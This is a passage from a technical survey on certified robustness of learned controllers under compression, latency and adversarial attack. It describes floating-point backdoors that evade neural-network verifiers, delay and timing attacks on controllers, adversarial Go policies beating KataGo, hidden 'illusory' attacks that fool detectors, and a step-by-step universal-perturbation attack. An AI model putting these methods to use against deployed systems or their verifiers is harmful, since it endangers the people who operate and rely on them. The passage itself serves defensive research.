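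Rounding lowers the braking threshold to 44 cm. At a reading of 52 cm, the original policy scores −0.6, just low enough to brake, while the rounded policy scores 2 and continues. At a true distance of 48 cm, the rounded policy scores 1 and continues, so the cart crashes even without an attacker.

Finer rounding can also invalidate the proof. With multiples of 1/64, 0.2 becomes 13/64 and the threshold falls to about 54.2 cm. An attacker can report a true distance of 49.5 cm as 54.5 cm, and the cart continues to 39.5 cm, too close to stop. With multiples of 1/256, 0.2 becomes 51/256, the threshold rises to about 55.2 cm, and the cart is still safe. The engineer has to check the rounded numbers to know this.

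Sometimes the engineer can adjust the old certificate instead of starting again. If rounding changes each action's score by at most *e*, it can reduce the best action's lead by at most 2*e*. For a policy with Lipschitz constant *L* and an original lead of *g*, the certified radius is then at least

r = (g − 2e) / 2L

This works only if the bound on *e* holds for every observation the attacker could produce. A large average lead does not protect the decisions where two actions score almost the same.

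Statistical guarantees have the same weakness. Cao and colleagues say that compressing a policy after verification invalidates its guarantee, so they search for small networks from the start. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) makes a similar point about smoothing, where pruning, quantisation or knowledge transfer could reduce the computation for each noisy copy, but the original guarantee may not hold for the new model.

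### Reusing a smoothing certificate

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, found a way to transfer a smoothing certificate to a modified network. Let *p* be a proven lower limit on the share of noisy copies for which the original network chooses the winning answer. Let ζ (zeta) be an upper limit on the share for which the two networks give different answers. The modified network must then choose the winner for at least p − ζ of the copies, so if this is more than half, its certified radius is at least

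r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p − ζ)

For the cart, suppose σ is 5 cm and *p* is 90%, which gives a radius of 6.4 cm. If the compressed policy disagrees on at most 1% of the copies, the radius shrinks to 6.1 cm and still covers a 5 cm attack. If *p* is 84.5%, the same disagreement shrinks the radius from 5.1 to 4.9 cm, which no longer covers the attack.

The method saves time because a share close to zero takes fewer samples to estimate than one near a half. In an example from Ugare and colleagues, an estimate to within half a percentage point takes about 41,500 samples if the true share is 5%, but 216,900 if it is 50%. On the image classifiers they tested, 8-bit quantisation and removing 10% of the weights both gave an average ζ of about 1% or less. Certification was up to 4.1 times as fast as certifying from scratch.

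Ugare and colleagues prove their formula, although Kumari and colleagues complain that techniques for reusing certificates often lack theoretical justification. The larger problem for a controller is that the method requires the original network's results for the same input. Engineers can use it to compare compressed policies on a fixed set of observations, but during operation the controller keeps receiving new observations that have no earlier certificate to reuse.

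### Proofs and the computer's arithmetic

Even without deliberate compression, the network on a computer differs slightly from the one in a proof. Floating-point numbers have limited precision, so the computer rounds after each operation, and the order of operations can affect the result. In single precision, which uses 32 bits, adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again. Therefore

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

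Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to defeat a verifier for image classifiers. They adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier could only just certify it. They then found the permitted change that came closest to altering the classifier's answer and added tiny random changes. Because of rounding errors, the running network misclassified an image that the verifier had certified as safe.

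This attack works only when a decision is very close to the limit of what the verifier will certify. An attacker who supplies the network itself can do much more damage. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid a sum like the one above inside a network that classifies handwritten digits. The sum's result activated a backdoor only under some computing conditions. One network was 98.11% accurate in double precision but only 0.11% accurate in single precision.

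The batch size could also trigger a backdoor. In one setup with a graphics card, a different network classified 0.11% of the digits correctly when it processed them one at a time, and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. An engineer who batches noisy copies to save time can therefore change the order of the arithmetic, and occasionally the action, without changing the weights.

Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, and every one missed at least two of the backdoors. They say that bound propagation can be reliable if the computer always performs the operations in the same order and the verifier exactly matches that order and the computer's precision and rounding. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which makes rounding errors easier to bound. Jia and Rinard also recommend quantised networks as one solution.

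Integer addition gives the same result in any order if the circuit has enough bits for the largest sum, as Kresse and Lampert's quantised design does. The same simple circuit can therefore provide both predictable timing and arithmetic that a verifier can reproduce exactly, which is a good argument for small policies on dedicated chips.

Verification doesn't become easy, though. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verifying a quantised network can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. But the proof allows the safety property to refer to individual output bits. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, argue that readers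 have wrongly blamed quantisation for the extra difficulty. They prove that the problem remains NP-complete when the network's number format is fixed, even for properties of individual bits.

A very small policy can avoid this difficulty because it has so few possible inputs that an engineer can check them all. Four 8-bit sensor readings give 2³², or about 4.3 billion, observations. A circuit that evaluates 100 million a second would get through them in 43 seconds. The engineer would then know the chip's action for every observation and could calculate each certified radius exactly. A fifth reading would increase the time to three hours, and a sixth to about a month. The list would still cover only single actions.

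### A fast policy can still be fooled

A faster network helps against tampering only if the designer uses the time saved for a defence. The cart's original policy with the 50 cm threshold would still continue on a false reading of 52 cm, even if it ran in 10 ns.

Compression might improve robustness directly, because rounding an observation can remove small differences. If the cart rounds every reading down to a multiple of 10 cm, changing 52 cm to 57 cm has no effect. But changing 49 cm to 50 cm raises the rounded reading from 40 cm to 50 cm, which can change the action.

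Kresse and Lampert measured the speed of their policies and how well they tolerated noise in the simulated sensor readings. The noise was random, with standard deviations of up to half of each reading's normal variation. The quantised policies earned about as much reward as the full-precision ones, or more, especially at high noise levels. The researchers suggest that training with rounded observations teaches a policy to act similarly on neighbouring steps. The lookup-table policies did about as well, except that the smallest ones lost more reward on Humanoid when the noise was strong.

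These experiments used random noise, which is much weaker than a deliberate attack of similar size. Humanoid has 376 inputs. If a policy's output were a sum of these inputs with equally large weights, independent random errors would mostly cancel out. An attacker who shifted every input by one standard deviation of the noise in the most harmful direction could change the output about 19 (√376) times as much as the noise typically does. Good results with noise are therefore weak evidence of how the policies would perform under attack.

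The lookup-table design's one absolute guarantee is that tampering with an input the policy does not use cannot change the action. Its Humanoid policies used an average of 275 of the 376 inputs, leaving 101 unused. An engineer can identify the unused inputs directly from the circuit, as can an attacker who has a copy of it.

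## Whether delay undoes a guarantee

A controller can meet every deadline and still act on old information. With a latency of 50 ms, the warehouse cart's position reading is off by 5 cm, which is as far as the attacker in the earlier examples could shift it.

On one view, delay is an engineering detail, because the proof establishes the right action and making the computer fast enough is someone else's job. *R³* (Li, Samanta and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach to training policies on a robot's own computer. It gives each part of the training an intermediate deadline and adjusts the batch size. The whole process finishes on time if every part does, and a controller's time budget works in the same way.

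On the other view, a guarantee has to cover delay. Even with a reliable bound on latency, the system keeps moving until an action takes effect. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) delay a trained policy's actions by a fixed number of steps and decide separately for each delay whether to certify the policy.

### What delay leaves of a certified radius

Let s(t) be the true state when the sensor takes its reading, and *o* the reading that reaches the policy. An attacker can shift the reading by up to ε, and the state moves by at most *v* per second. If the action takes effect τ seconds later, then

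‖o − s(t)‖ ≤ ε and ‖s(t + τ) − s(t)‖ ≤ vτ

so the reading differs from the state at the moment of action by at most ε + vτ. Suppose the action has a certified radius *r* around *o*. The policy would choose the same action for the current state as long as ε + vτ is less than *r*, which leaves the attacker

r − vτ

Here is an illustration with r = 0.10 m and v = 2 m/s:

| Latency | Movement before the action | Radius left for the attacker |
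|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 m | 0.10 m |
| 10 ms | 0.02 m | 0.08 m |
| 20 ms | 0.04 m | 0.06 m |
| 50 ms | 0.10 m | None |

These numbers are invented. They assume that the speed limit holds in every direction and includes the movement of obstacles, that the latency is the worst case, and that the policy uses only the current reading. The radius and the movement must also be in the same units, which is easy for a distance sensor but not for a camera. With the smoothing noise that Sun and colleagues used on Atari games, 100 copies could certify a radius of at most 0.116. A single pixel that turns from black to white as the ball moves is a change of 1, so one frame of delay could cause a change more than eight times that radius.

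The original certificate remains true despite the delay, because an attacker within the limit still could not have changed the action for that reading. But the certificate doesn't cover the later state, and the pallet's safety depends on where the cart is when it brakes.

The formula is also pessimistic, because it treats all movement as unpredictable. A controller that knows the speed can estimate where the system will be when the action takes effect, and run the policy on that estimate. Then only the error in the estimate is subtracted from the radius. If the speed is known to be 2 m/s to within 10%, the error after 50 ms is at most 1 cm, and 9 cm of the radius remains. An attacker who can also falsify the speed reading by 0.5 m/s can reduce that by another 2.5 cm.

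### When a longer computation weakens the guarantee

A slower defence can produce a larger radius, but the system moves while the defence runs. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) identifies safety checks on the chosen action as one source of delay in real systems.

These effects work against each other in the cart example. Suppose the cart uses the voting method from earlier, with noise of σ = 5 cm and α = 0.05. The method uses one noisy copy to select the action and a fresh batch to test it. The network runs take 0.25 ms each, one after another, and every copy gives the same action. The cart moves 0.1 cm per millisecond.

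| Fresh copies | Time for all runs | Certified radius | Left for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 4.5 ms | 4.9 cm | 4.5 cm |
| 50 | 12.8 ms | 7.9 cm | 6.6 cm |
| 100 | 25.3 ms | 9.4 cm | 6.9 cm |
| 300 | 75.3 ms | 11.6 cm | 4.1 cm |

All four batches finish within the cart's 100 ms control period. The largest, with 300 copies, produces the largest certified radius, but by the time it finishes the cart has moved 7.5 cm and the certificate no longer covers a 5 cm attack. The best choice is about 90 copies, although the deadline and certified radius alone would favor 300.

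With *CROP*'s 10,000 copies per step, the cart would travel at least 2 metres before it acted, so a radius of a few centimetres would not help.

### Delay without an attacker

Delay can also destroy stability when every reading is accurate. In the earlier Lyapunov example, correcting a machine's distance *x* from its target by 0.7 times the measured value turned growth of 20% per step into a halving. If the correction uses a measurement from *n* steps earlier, the rule becomes

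x(t + 1) = 1.2 x(t) − 0.7 x(t − n)

With n = 1 the machine still settles, but it overshoots on the way. The proof based on V(x) = x² fails because x² sometimes grows from one step to the next. The system is stable, but proving this would require a different argument.

With n = 2 the machine is unstable. If it has been resting 1 cm from its target, it overshoots to 1.5 cm on the other side, swings back to 2.1 cm, and the swings keep growing.

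A gentler correction tolerates more delay. If the policy subtracts only 0.3 times the measured distance, the machine settles even with a two-step delay. But, as before, a gentler correction also lets an attacker hold the machine at least 3ε off target instead of 1.4ε. The designer therefore has to choose the strength of the correction and the allowed delay together.

A proof for the whole loop can include the delay from the start, as the switching margin for a safety guard does. Policy smoothing can also include it, because Kumar and colleagues' theorem allows the environment to have a hidden memory, and a queue of delayed actions is a memory of this kind. The resulting bound on the return covers the delay if the recorded runs contain the same delay as the deployed system, but not if they were recorded without it.

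### Training for a world that keeps moving

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the state stays fixed while the policy computes an action. Ramstedt and Pal (2019) dropped this assumption and proposed real-time reinforcement learning, a model in which the state evolves during action selection, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues put it.

In its simplest form, choosing an action takes exactly one control period. While the policy works on the reading s(t), the machine carries out the action from the step before. The policy therefore needs both as its input:

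x(t) = (s(t), a(t − 1))

Suppose the cart has a one-step delay and reads 58 cm while already carrying out "continue". It will be at 48 cm when the next action takes effect. A policy trained without delay continues at a reading of 58 cm, so the cart ends up at 38 cm, too close to stop. If the policy is trained with the delay, it can learn to brake at 58 cm. Its braking threshold moves from 50 to 60 cm, and the designer has to raise it to 65 cm to cover a 5 cm attack.

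With a delay of *n* steps, the policy needs the last *n* actions as input. The simulated humanoid Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used has 67 observations and 21 actions, so a 20-step delay would add 420 numbers to the policy's input. These don't necessarily help an attacker, because the controller can store its own past actions, and in a method such as CARRL the designer can set the attack limit on those inputs to zero.

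The model assumes a known, fixed delay, while real latency varies. A policy can learn to compensate for movement it can predict, but not for a pallet that somebody unexpectedly pushes into the cart's path during the delay. Training a policy to handle delay also does not guarantee that it will withstand attacks, so the trained policy needs its own certificate that accounts for the delay.

Yin and colleagues used similar ideas on the robot arm that fits pegs into holes. During the first stage of training, the policy received the five previous time steps, including its own earlier actions. They also measured the delay in the arm's motors, friction, and the inertia of the moving parts, and varied the delay in simulation by up to two steps. With these measurements, the simulated joints followed the real ones to within 2°, compared with about 7° when all three values were left at zero, so the comparison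 doesn't isolate the effect of delay.

Their controller also works at two speeds. The policy sets a new target position for the gripper ten times a second, and a simple formula turns the current target into motor commands 500 times a second. If the policy is late, the arm keeps moving smoothly towards its last target. This prevents jerky motion, but the target may be out of date or based on a false reading.

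### Staggered copies of a slow policy

A large network may need several control periods to choose one action. Staggered asynchronous inference runs several copies of the network with offset starts so that an action is ready every period. For example, if the network takes 50 ms and the control period is 10 ms, five copies started 10 ms apart together produce an action every 10 ms.

However many copies run, every action still depends on a reading 50 ms old. In the illustration with a 0.10 m radius and a speed of 2 m/s, that delay would use up the whole radius and leave no margin for an attack. The electron-beam controller built by Scomparin and colleagues overlaps its decisions in a similar way.

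The copies also need enough hardware to run without slowing each other down. If one run occasionally takes 80 ms, its action may arrive after newer ones, and the controller has to discard that action to avoid undoing a more recent decision. To meet a hard deadline, the designer would need eight copies rather than five. Staggering suits systems that need frequent actions and change predictably, but helps little when a system has to react quickly to something new.

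### How policies cope with fixed delays

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested delays of 0 to 20 steps on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. They trained two reinforcement learning algorithms on each task for 30,000 runs, with five random seeds. The delay was present throughout training, so the results show how much delay a policy can learn to handle.

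Performance fell as the delay grew. Delaying the observations hurt performance about as much as delaying the actions, which supports using a single figure for latency wherever it arises in the loop. Delaying only the reward did much less harm on most tasks.

The researchers also separated latency from throughput, the number of observations a controller can process per second. They simulated low throughput by repeating each action for several steps. The four-legged robot tolerated this better than the pole or the two-legged robot, although it has more joints to control. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute this to its natural stability.

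Short delays looked fairly harmless by themselves. The easiest setting delayed actions and observations by three steps each, and policies that faced one difficulty at a time came close to their best performance. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues then combined these delays with delayed rewards, sensor noise, failing sensors, changes to the machine and irrelevant extra inputs. One algorithm's average score fell from 983 to 514 on the two-legged robot and from 934 to 103 on the humanoid. The experiment can't show how much of the loss came from delay, but it suggests that testing delay and faulty readings separately can make a controller look much more robust than it is.

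### Certificates under delay

GS and colleagues instead asked how a delay affects a finished policy. They treat the policy as supplied by someone else, so the tester can send it observations and receive actions but can't look inside.

A run counts as a failure if the policy doesn't complete its task or if its total safety cost exceeds 100. After 10,000 runs, the tester uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which is valid for any number of runs, to calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate. The policy is certified if this limit is at most 5%. The delay tests cover 12 combinations of delay and action noise for each policy, and GS and colleagues adjust the limits so that all 12 hold at once with 90% confidence.

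They tested four policies on a simulated car. PPO and TRPO are standard training algorithms, and the versions marked "Lag" also limit the safety cost during training. These are the failure rates without action noise:

| Policy | No delay | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 19.5% | 18.2% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| PPO-Lag | 13.7% | 17.6% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| TRPO | 19.7% | 17.8% | 15.4% | 13.3% |
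| TRPO-Lag | 4.6% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.2% |

Three of the policies fail the test at every delay, including zero, so they had no guarantee that delay could undo. PPO and TRPO even fail less often as the delay grows. Both completed the task in all of these runs, so the improvement came entirely from fewer safety violations. Perhaps a delayed car covers less ground and meets fewer hazards, but the experiments don't test this.

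The strangest result is that TRPO-Lag qualifies for a certificate only when its actions are delayed. The upper limit on its failure rate is 5.13% without delay, which is just too high, and between 4.62% and 4.70% with delays of one, two and five steps. Delay probably has no real benefit here. The failure rates of 4.6% without delay and 4.1% with delay differ by about 1.7 standard errors, and another 10,000 undelayed runs in the same study gave a failure rate of 4.8%. The main text of *CORE-RL* describes this policy as unreliable under delay, which doesn't match the detailed results.

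A five-step delay did make the policy less useful, cutting its average reward by about a fifth, from 23.35 to 18.59. The certified lower bound on that reward was uninformative even without delay, at −286. Its calculation allows for a reward range of about 20,000 points, so the margin for sampling error is far larger than the reward.

The study has only one trained policy per algorithm, so it can't show that one algorithm copes with delay better than another. It also gives delays in steps, and the length of a step depends on the controller. Five steps would be 50 ms for a controller that acts 100 times a second, but half a second for the cart.

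GS and colleagues did not test delay combined with false readings, which matters for security. The formula r − vτ predicts that delay and tampering should be worse together, but all the delay tests used accurate readings. In separate tests without delay, moderate random noise on the readings raised TRPO-Lag's failure rate to 56%, far more than any delay did. A bounded "adversarial" disturbance with a slightly higher setting left the rate at 4.7%. If the two settings use the same scale, this attack was probably weak, because a competent attacker should do at least as much damage as random noise.

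### Attacks that make a controller late

An attacker can cause delay in two ways: by making the controller compute for longer, or by holding up its messages.

When computing time depends on the input, an attacker can try to cause a delay by looking for a reading within the permitted limit that takes especially long to process. Computing time varies in this way with exact verification, adaptive sampling, early exits and guards that search for a safe action only when they predict danger. An attacker with access to the same computer can cause a delay without a special reading by keeping the processors busy.

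The second kind of attack needs no false data. Suppose the cart is 48 cm from the pallet and uses the safer 55 cm threshold. An attacker holds back the new reading and lets the controller receive the previous one, 58 cm. The cart continues to 38 cm and crashes. The old reading is off by 10 cm, twice what the safety proof allowed for, but it is genuine, so a digital signature would not reveal the attack. At speed v, a reading that is τ seconds old can be wrong by vτ, so an attacker who controls the delay controls the size of the error.

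The experiments described above don't show how well such attacks work on learned controllers. Dulac-Arnold et al. and GS et al. kept the delay constant within each test, but an attacker could delay only the one decision that matters. The quadrotor usually succeeded despite dropped video frames, but those losses were accidental, and an attacker would choose which frames to remove.

### Limiting the delay

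The simplest defence against slow computation is to make it take the same time for every input. The designer fixes the number of noisy copies, avoids early exits and uses bounds that need no search. The controller can also hold an early result until a set moment, so the delay is constant and the designer can train the policy for it. This may lower ordinary performance, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee, because r − vτ has to use the worst-case latency anyway.

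Fixed computing time doesn't help against late messages, but the sensor can timestamp each reading so that the controller can check its age. With a radius of 0.10 m, a speed of 2 m/s and an attack limit of 0.05 m, a reading is too old after 25 ms. The sensor has to sign the timestamp together with the reading, or the attacker could change the timestamp. The sensor's and controller's clocks must also agree, since each millisecond of error uses up another 2 mm of the radius.

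When a result is late or a reading is too old, a time-out switches control to a fallback. The timer has to leave enough time for the fallback to act. In the earlier 10 ms budget, actuation can take 2.5 ms, so the controller must stop waiting for the policy after 7.5 ms at the latest. The timer also needs to run independently of the policy's processor, or an overload could stop both. If the fallback is braking, though, an attacker who can cause delays can stop the cart whenever they like.

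A designer can instead prove that the system tolerates a limited number of missed deadlines. Suppose the controller in the Lyapunov example discards late corrections and does nothing in those periods. After three misses and one on-time correction, the distance has changed by a factor of

1.2³ × 0.5 = 0.86

so the machine still approaches its target. With four misses in a row before each correction, the factor is 1.04 and the machine drifts away. Discarding late corrections is clearly better here than using them. The machine tolerates losing three out of four, but became unstable when every correction arrived two steps late.

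Missed deadlines make tampering more effective, even when the system remains stable. If an attacker can shift each measurement by up to ε, the farthest they can keep the machine from its target in the long run is:

| Misses before each on-time correction | Largest distance from the target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4ε |
| 1 | 2.1ε |
| 2 | 3.6ε |
| 3 | 8.9ε |
| 4 | No limit |

A proof of this kind requires a limit on consecutive missed deadlines, not just on the average miss rate. If a controller acts 100 times a second and misses 5% of its deadlines at random, it will miss four in a row about once every half hour. An attacker who can block messages can cause such a run at any time and repeat it for as long as the access lasts.

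## Whether a bound on input tampering amounts to security

With a braking threshold of 55 cm, the warehouse cart is provably safe as long as nobody shifts its distance reading by more than 5 cm. But an attacker who can shift the reading by 5 cm can probably shift it by 50 cm, and the proof doesn't cover that. Critics therefore doubt that a certificate against small changes is worth the milliseconds it takes. Supporters of such certificates reply that a proof with a known limit is better than a defence that works only until someone finds a stronger attack.

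### The case for a limited guarantee

Defences without proofs often fail once attackers adapt to them. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) describes this problem for universal perturbations, fixed patterns that mislead a network when added to almost any input. If engineers retrain the network to resist one pattern, an attacker can easily compute another. A certificate ends this cycle for perturbations within its bound, because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

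Input errors can also be accidental. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, treat natural disturbances and deliberate attacks as one problem, since both make the real system differ from the simulator in which the policy learned. If the cart's sensor is accurate to within 2 cm, a certificate for 5 cm covers the sensor's errors and leaves 3 cm for tampering. The 2 cm comes from the sensor's specifications, so this part of the guarantee doesn't depend on what attackers do.

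Attackers may also be weaker than the worst case. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker may first have to get past well-protected sensors, which limits how often and how strongly they can interfere. This makes a small ε more plausible, but it also means a policy trained for the worst case may give up reward to resist attacks that never happen.

### What the limits mean physically

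Cameras commonly record brightness in 256 levels, so a limit of 1/255 per pixel allows a change of one level, which people can't see. An attacker must control every pixel separately to make full use of this limit, which requires access to the digital image. In Tekgul and Marchal's Atari experiments, the attacker changes each frame after the software converts it to grey and shrinks it to 84 × 84 pixels.

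An attacker who can only put a sticker in front of the camera, covering 1% of the image, affects about 70 pixels but can turn them from black to white, which is 255 times the limit. A passing cloud can also change the brightness by more than one level, so the sensor-noise argument is weaker for cameras than for distance sensors.

An attack can be invisible and still larger than a certificate covers. Changing all 7,056 pixels by one level gives a combined (L2) change of 84/255, or 0.33, nearly three times the largest change S-DQN could certify with 100 copies in its Atari tests.

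A limit of 0.1 m on position error is easier to interpret. In the pedestrian task from the CARRL experiments, the robot travels that far in a tenth of a second. If the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the total error can reach 0.14 m. A good laser rangefinder is accurate to a few centimetres, so the limit covers its normal error and leaves some room for tampering. A satellite receiver can be off by several metres without an attack, and a forged satellite signal can shift the reported position much further.

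Researchers often justify small limits on tampering by assuming that attackers want to avoid notice. Tekgul and Marchal exclude attacks they consider easy to detect, such as swapping one video frame for another. However, an attacker may not need to falsify anything, and large falsifications can be hard to detect.

### Beating Go programs with legal moves

KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to defeat it using only legal moves. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Each opponent played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.

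The first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then prohibited such passes and trained a second opponent, which gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and leave it undefended when it is about to be captured. The second opponent won all 1,048 games against the modified program playing without search, but both opponents lose to human amateurs.

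More search time helps KataGo resist the ring attack, but the attack still won 72% of games when KataGo used 10 million visits (roughly, positions examined) per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was already in use, as KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to the program's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns learning. For the third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different type of network. They then trained new opponents against each defended program. The 27% in the table below is an additional result for the December 2023 network, from *Beyond the Board* by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study.

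| Defence | Visits per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network and opponent | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on more attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but each failed against at least one opponent trained to beat it. After the nine rounds, another new opponent won 81% of games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Learning to resist fixed attacks also took less computing than finding them, by a factor of 18 in the nine-round experiment.

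In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer said that two of the supposedly different attacks still exploit ring-shaped groups. KataGo may therefore have fewer separate weaknesses than there are successful attacks. Tseng and colleagues did find one different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. That attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

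No certificate against observation attacks could have prevented these losses, because KataGo receives the exact board position and the perturbation is therefore zero. A Go program has no millisecond deadline, but the same problem can arise for a vehicle, which also shares its surroundings with other agents. Suppose the cart correctly reads 55 cm and drives 10 cm forward, which would leave 45 cm, but someone pushes the pallet 10 cm towards it at the same time. The cart is then 35 cm away, too close to stop, although every reading was accurate. To cover this attack, the proof would have to include the pallet's movement.

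*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to environments shared by several parties. It argues that noise-based defences and existing detectors work only against attackers who manipulate the environment, so they don't help against agents that mislead a policy through their behaviour.

### Large changes that look normal

An attacker who does falsify readings can change them substantially without making them look suspicious. Suppose a pallet blocks the left lane in a third of runs and the right lane in the other two-thirds. If the attacker always reports the wrong lane, the cart crashes every time, but "left" appears twice as often as it should. The attacker can instead lie every time the left lane is blocked and half the time when the right lane is blocked. The reports then have their normal frequencies, and the cart still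 crashes in two-thirds of runs.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, developed this idea into a general method. Their attacker solves

minimise the policy's return, subject to KL(normal runs ‖ attacked runs) ≤ κ

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the distributions of observation and action sequences in normal and attacked runs. At κ = 0, no detector that relies on these sequences can do better than guessing.

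An attacker can build such an attack by falsifying the starting state and then simulating what would have followed from it. Suppose the cart's runs normally start between 1 and 2 m from the pallet. The attacker reports a true distance of 1 m as 1.5 m, then subtracts 10 cm every time the cart continues. Each change in the reading matches the wheel speed, so comparing the two doesn't expose the attack. The reading is wrong by 50 cm throughout, ten times the limit in the cart's proof.

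Franzmeyer and colleagues tested learned attacks of this kind on four simulated control tasks. They gave the policy a detector tuned to raise false alarms in 3% of normal runs. The detector caught earlier types of attack almost every time but rarely caught the hidden ones. The hidden attacks reduced the reward by less, so an attacker would do better with them only against a policy with a detector. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks also found the hidden attacks about as suspicious as normal runs, but a sample that small can't rule out a moderate difference.

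In the researchers' tests, randomized smoothing improved performance under attack by 61% on average when the attacker could change each observation by up to 0.05, but by only 15% when the limit was 0.2. One of the tasks was Cartpole, where the run normally ends once the pole leans by about 0.21 radians, or 12°. If the limit applies directly to the readings, a change of 0.2 could hide almost all of that lean.

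The method assumes that the policy receives no honest reward signal while it operates. A warehouse operator would notice a crash, but only afterwards.

### Giving the limit a physical basis

If an attacker can make the cart's only distance sensor report any distance, the right value of ε is the sensor's full range. A cautious method such as CARRL would then brake at every reading. Certificates are more useful if something in the system limits changes to a smaller ε.

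A second sensor can do this. Suppose the cart has two distance sensors, each accurate to 1 cm, and an attacker controls one of them, but nobody knows which. The cart uses the first sensor and brakes if the two differ by more than 5 cm. If the attacker controls the first sensor, its reading can be wrong by at most 6 cm before the cart brakes. A threshold of 56 cm keeps the cart safe from anything this attacker can report, including the hidden attack that starts with a 50 cm error.

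The comparison takes one subtraction per reading, and the limit now follows from the cart's design. Whether ε = 6 cm is realistic depends on how hard it is to falsify both sensors together, which a proof about the network can't establish.

### The attacker's deadline

An attacker who calculates a new change for every observation also has to finish on time. The Atari games in Tekgul and Marchal's experiments produce 60 frames a second, or one every 16.7 ms. The policy takes some of that time to respond, which leaves the attacker about 16 ms.

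The researchers avoided most of this work by computing universal perturbations in advance. Their attack, UAP-S, needs a copy of the policy network and works as follows:

1. The attacker records one game and keeps the observations for which the choice of action matters most.
2. Starting with an empty pattern, the program adds it to each recorded observation. If the policy's action doesn't change, the program finds the smallest addition that changes it and includes this in the pattern.
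3. The program trims the pattern to the limit ε and repeats the process until it changes the action for 95% of the recorded observations, or reaches a maximum number of rounds.
4. During later games, the attacker simply adds the finished pattern to each incoming frame.

The table shows the times for a policy that plays Pong by choosing the action with the highest Q-value. OSFW is an earlier attack that calculates one pattern from the first part of each game, and OSFW(U) is a version that calculates it in advance. UAP-O uses the same pattern for every frame, while UAP-S uses a different one for each of the four frames in an observation.

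| Attack | Preparation before the game | Computation during the game |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | None | 1.3 ms |
| OSFW | None | 5.3 s |
| OSFW(U) | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms |
| UAP-S | 36.4 s | 0.027 ms |
| UAP-O | 138.3 s | 0.027 ms |

The fast gradient sign method also meets the 16 ms deadline, but it changes all four frames at once. The policy has already stored three of them, so the attacker would have to rewrite the policy's memory. The precomputed patterns avoid this because the attacker adds them to the frames as they arrive.

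With a limit of 0.004 on input changes, about one brightness level, UAP-S reduced the return by more than half for every policy in all three games. At 0.01, all the attacks destroyed performance, except for one policy playing Freeway. Random noise of the same size did little harm. On two simulated walking robots, the attacks needed a limit of about 0.2 to work well, partly because they targeted the network's estimate of future reward instead of its actions.

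A faster controller therefore doesn't necessarily leave the attacker too little time. An attack that takes 0.027 ms would fit even into a tokamak's 0.1 ms control period. The qubit controller's 0.856 µs cycle is too short for that attack, but a dedicated circuit could add a stored pattern far faster than a desktop computer. The defender has much more to compute, and in the earlier example needs 25 ms for 100 noisy copies, over 900 times as long as adding the pattern takes.

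### Detecting an attack from the policy's actions

Tekgul and Marchal also developed the detector AD3. For each pair of actions, it counts how often one follows the other. It learns the normal frequencies from 12 games without an attack and uses another 24 to set an alarm threshold. During operation, it raises the alarm if the current frequencies stay too far from normal for too long.

In Pong, AD3 detected every attack and raised no false alarms over ten games per setting. In Breakout, an attacked game could end after as few as 112 steps, leaving the detector little data. In the worst case, it detected only a fifth of the attacked games, and a fifth of its alarms were correct.

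AD3 is also slow to react, although counting pairs of actions takes little computation. In Pong, it ignores the first 400 steps, or about 27 seconds at the policy's 15 actions a second, because the frequencies are still unstable. A vehicle could crash in the first second, but Pong allows the delay because a game continues until one side has 21 points, and the researchers counted an attacked game as not lost if the alarm came before the end.

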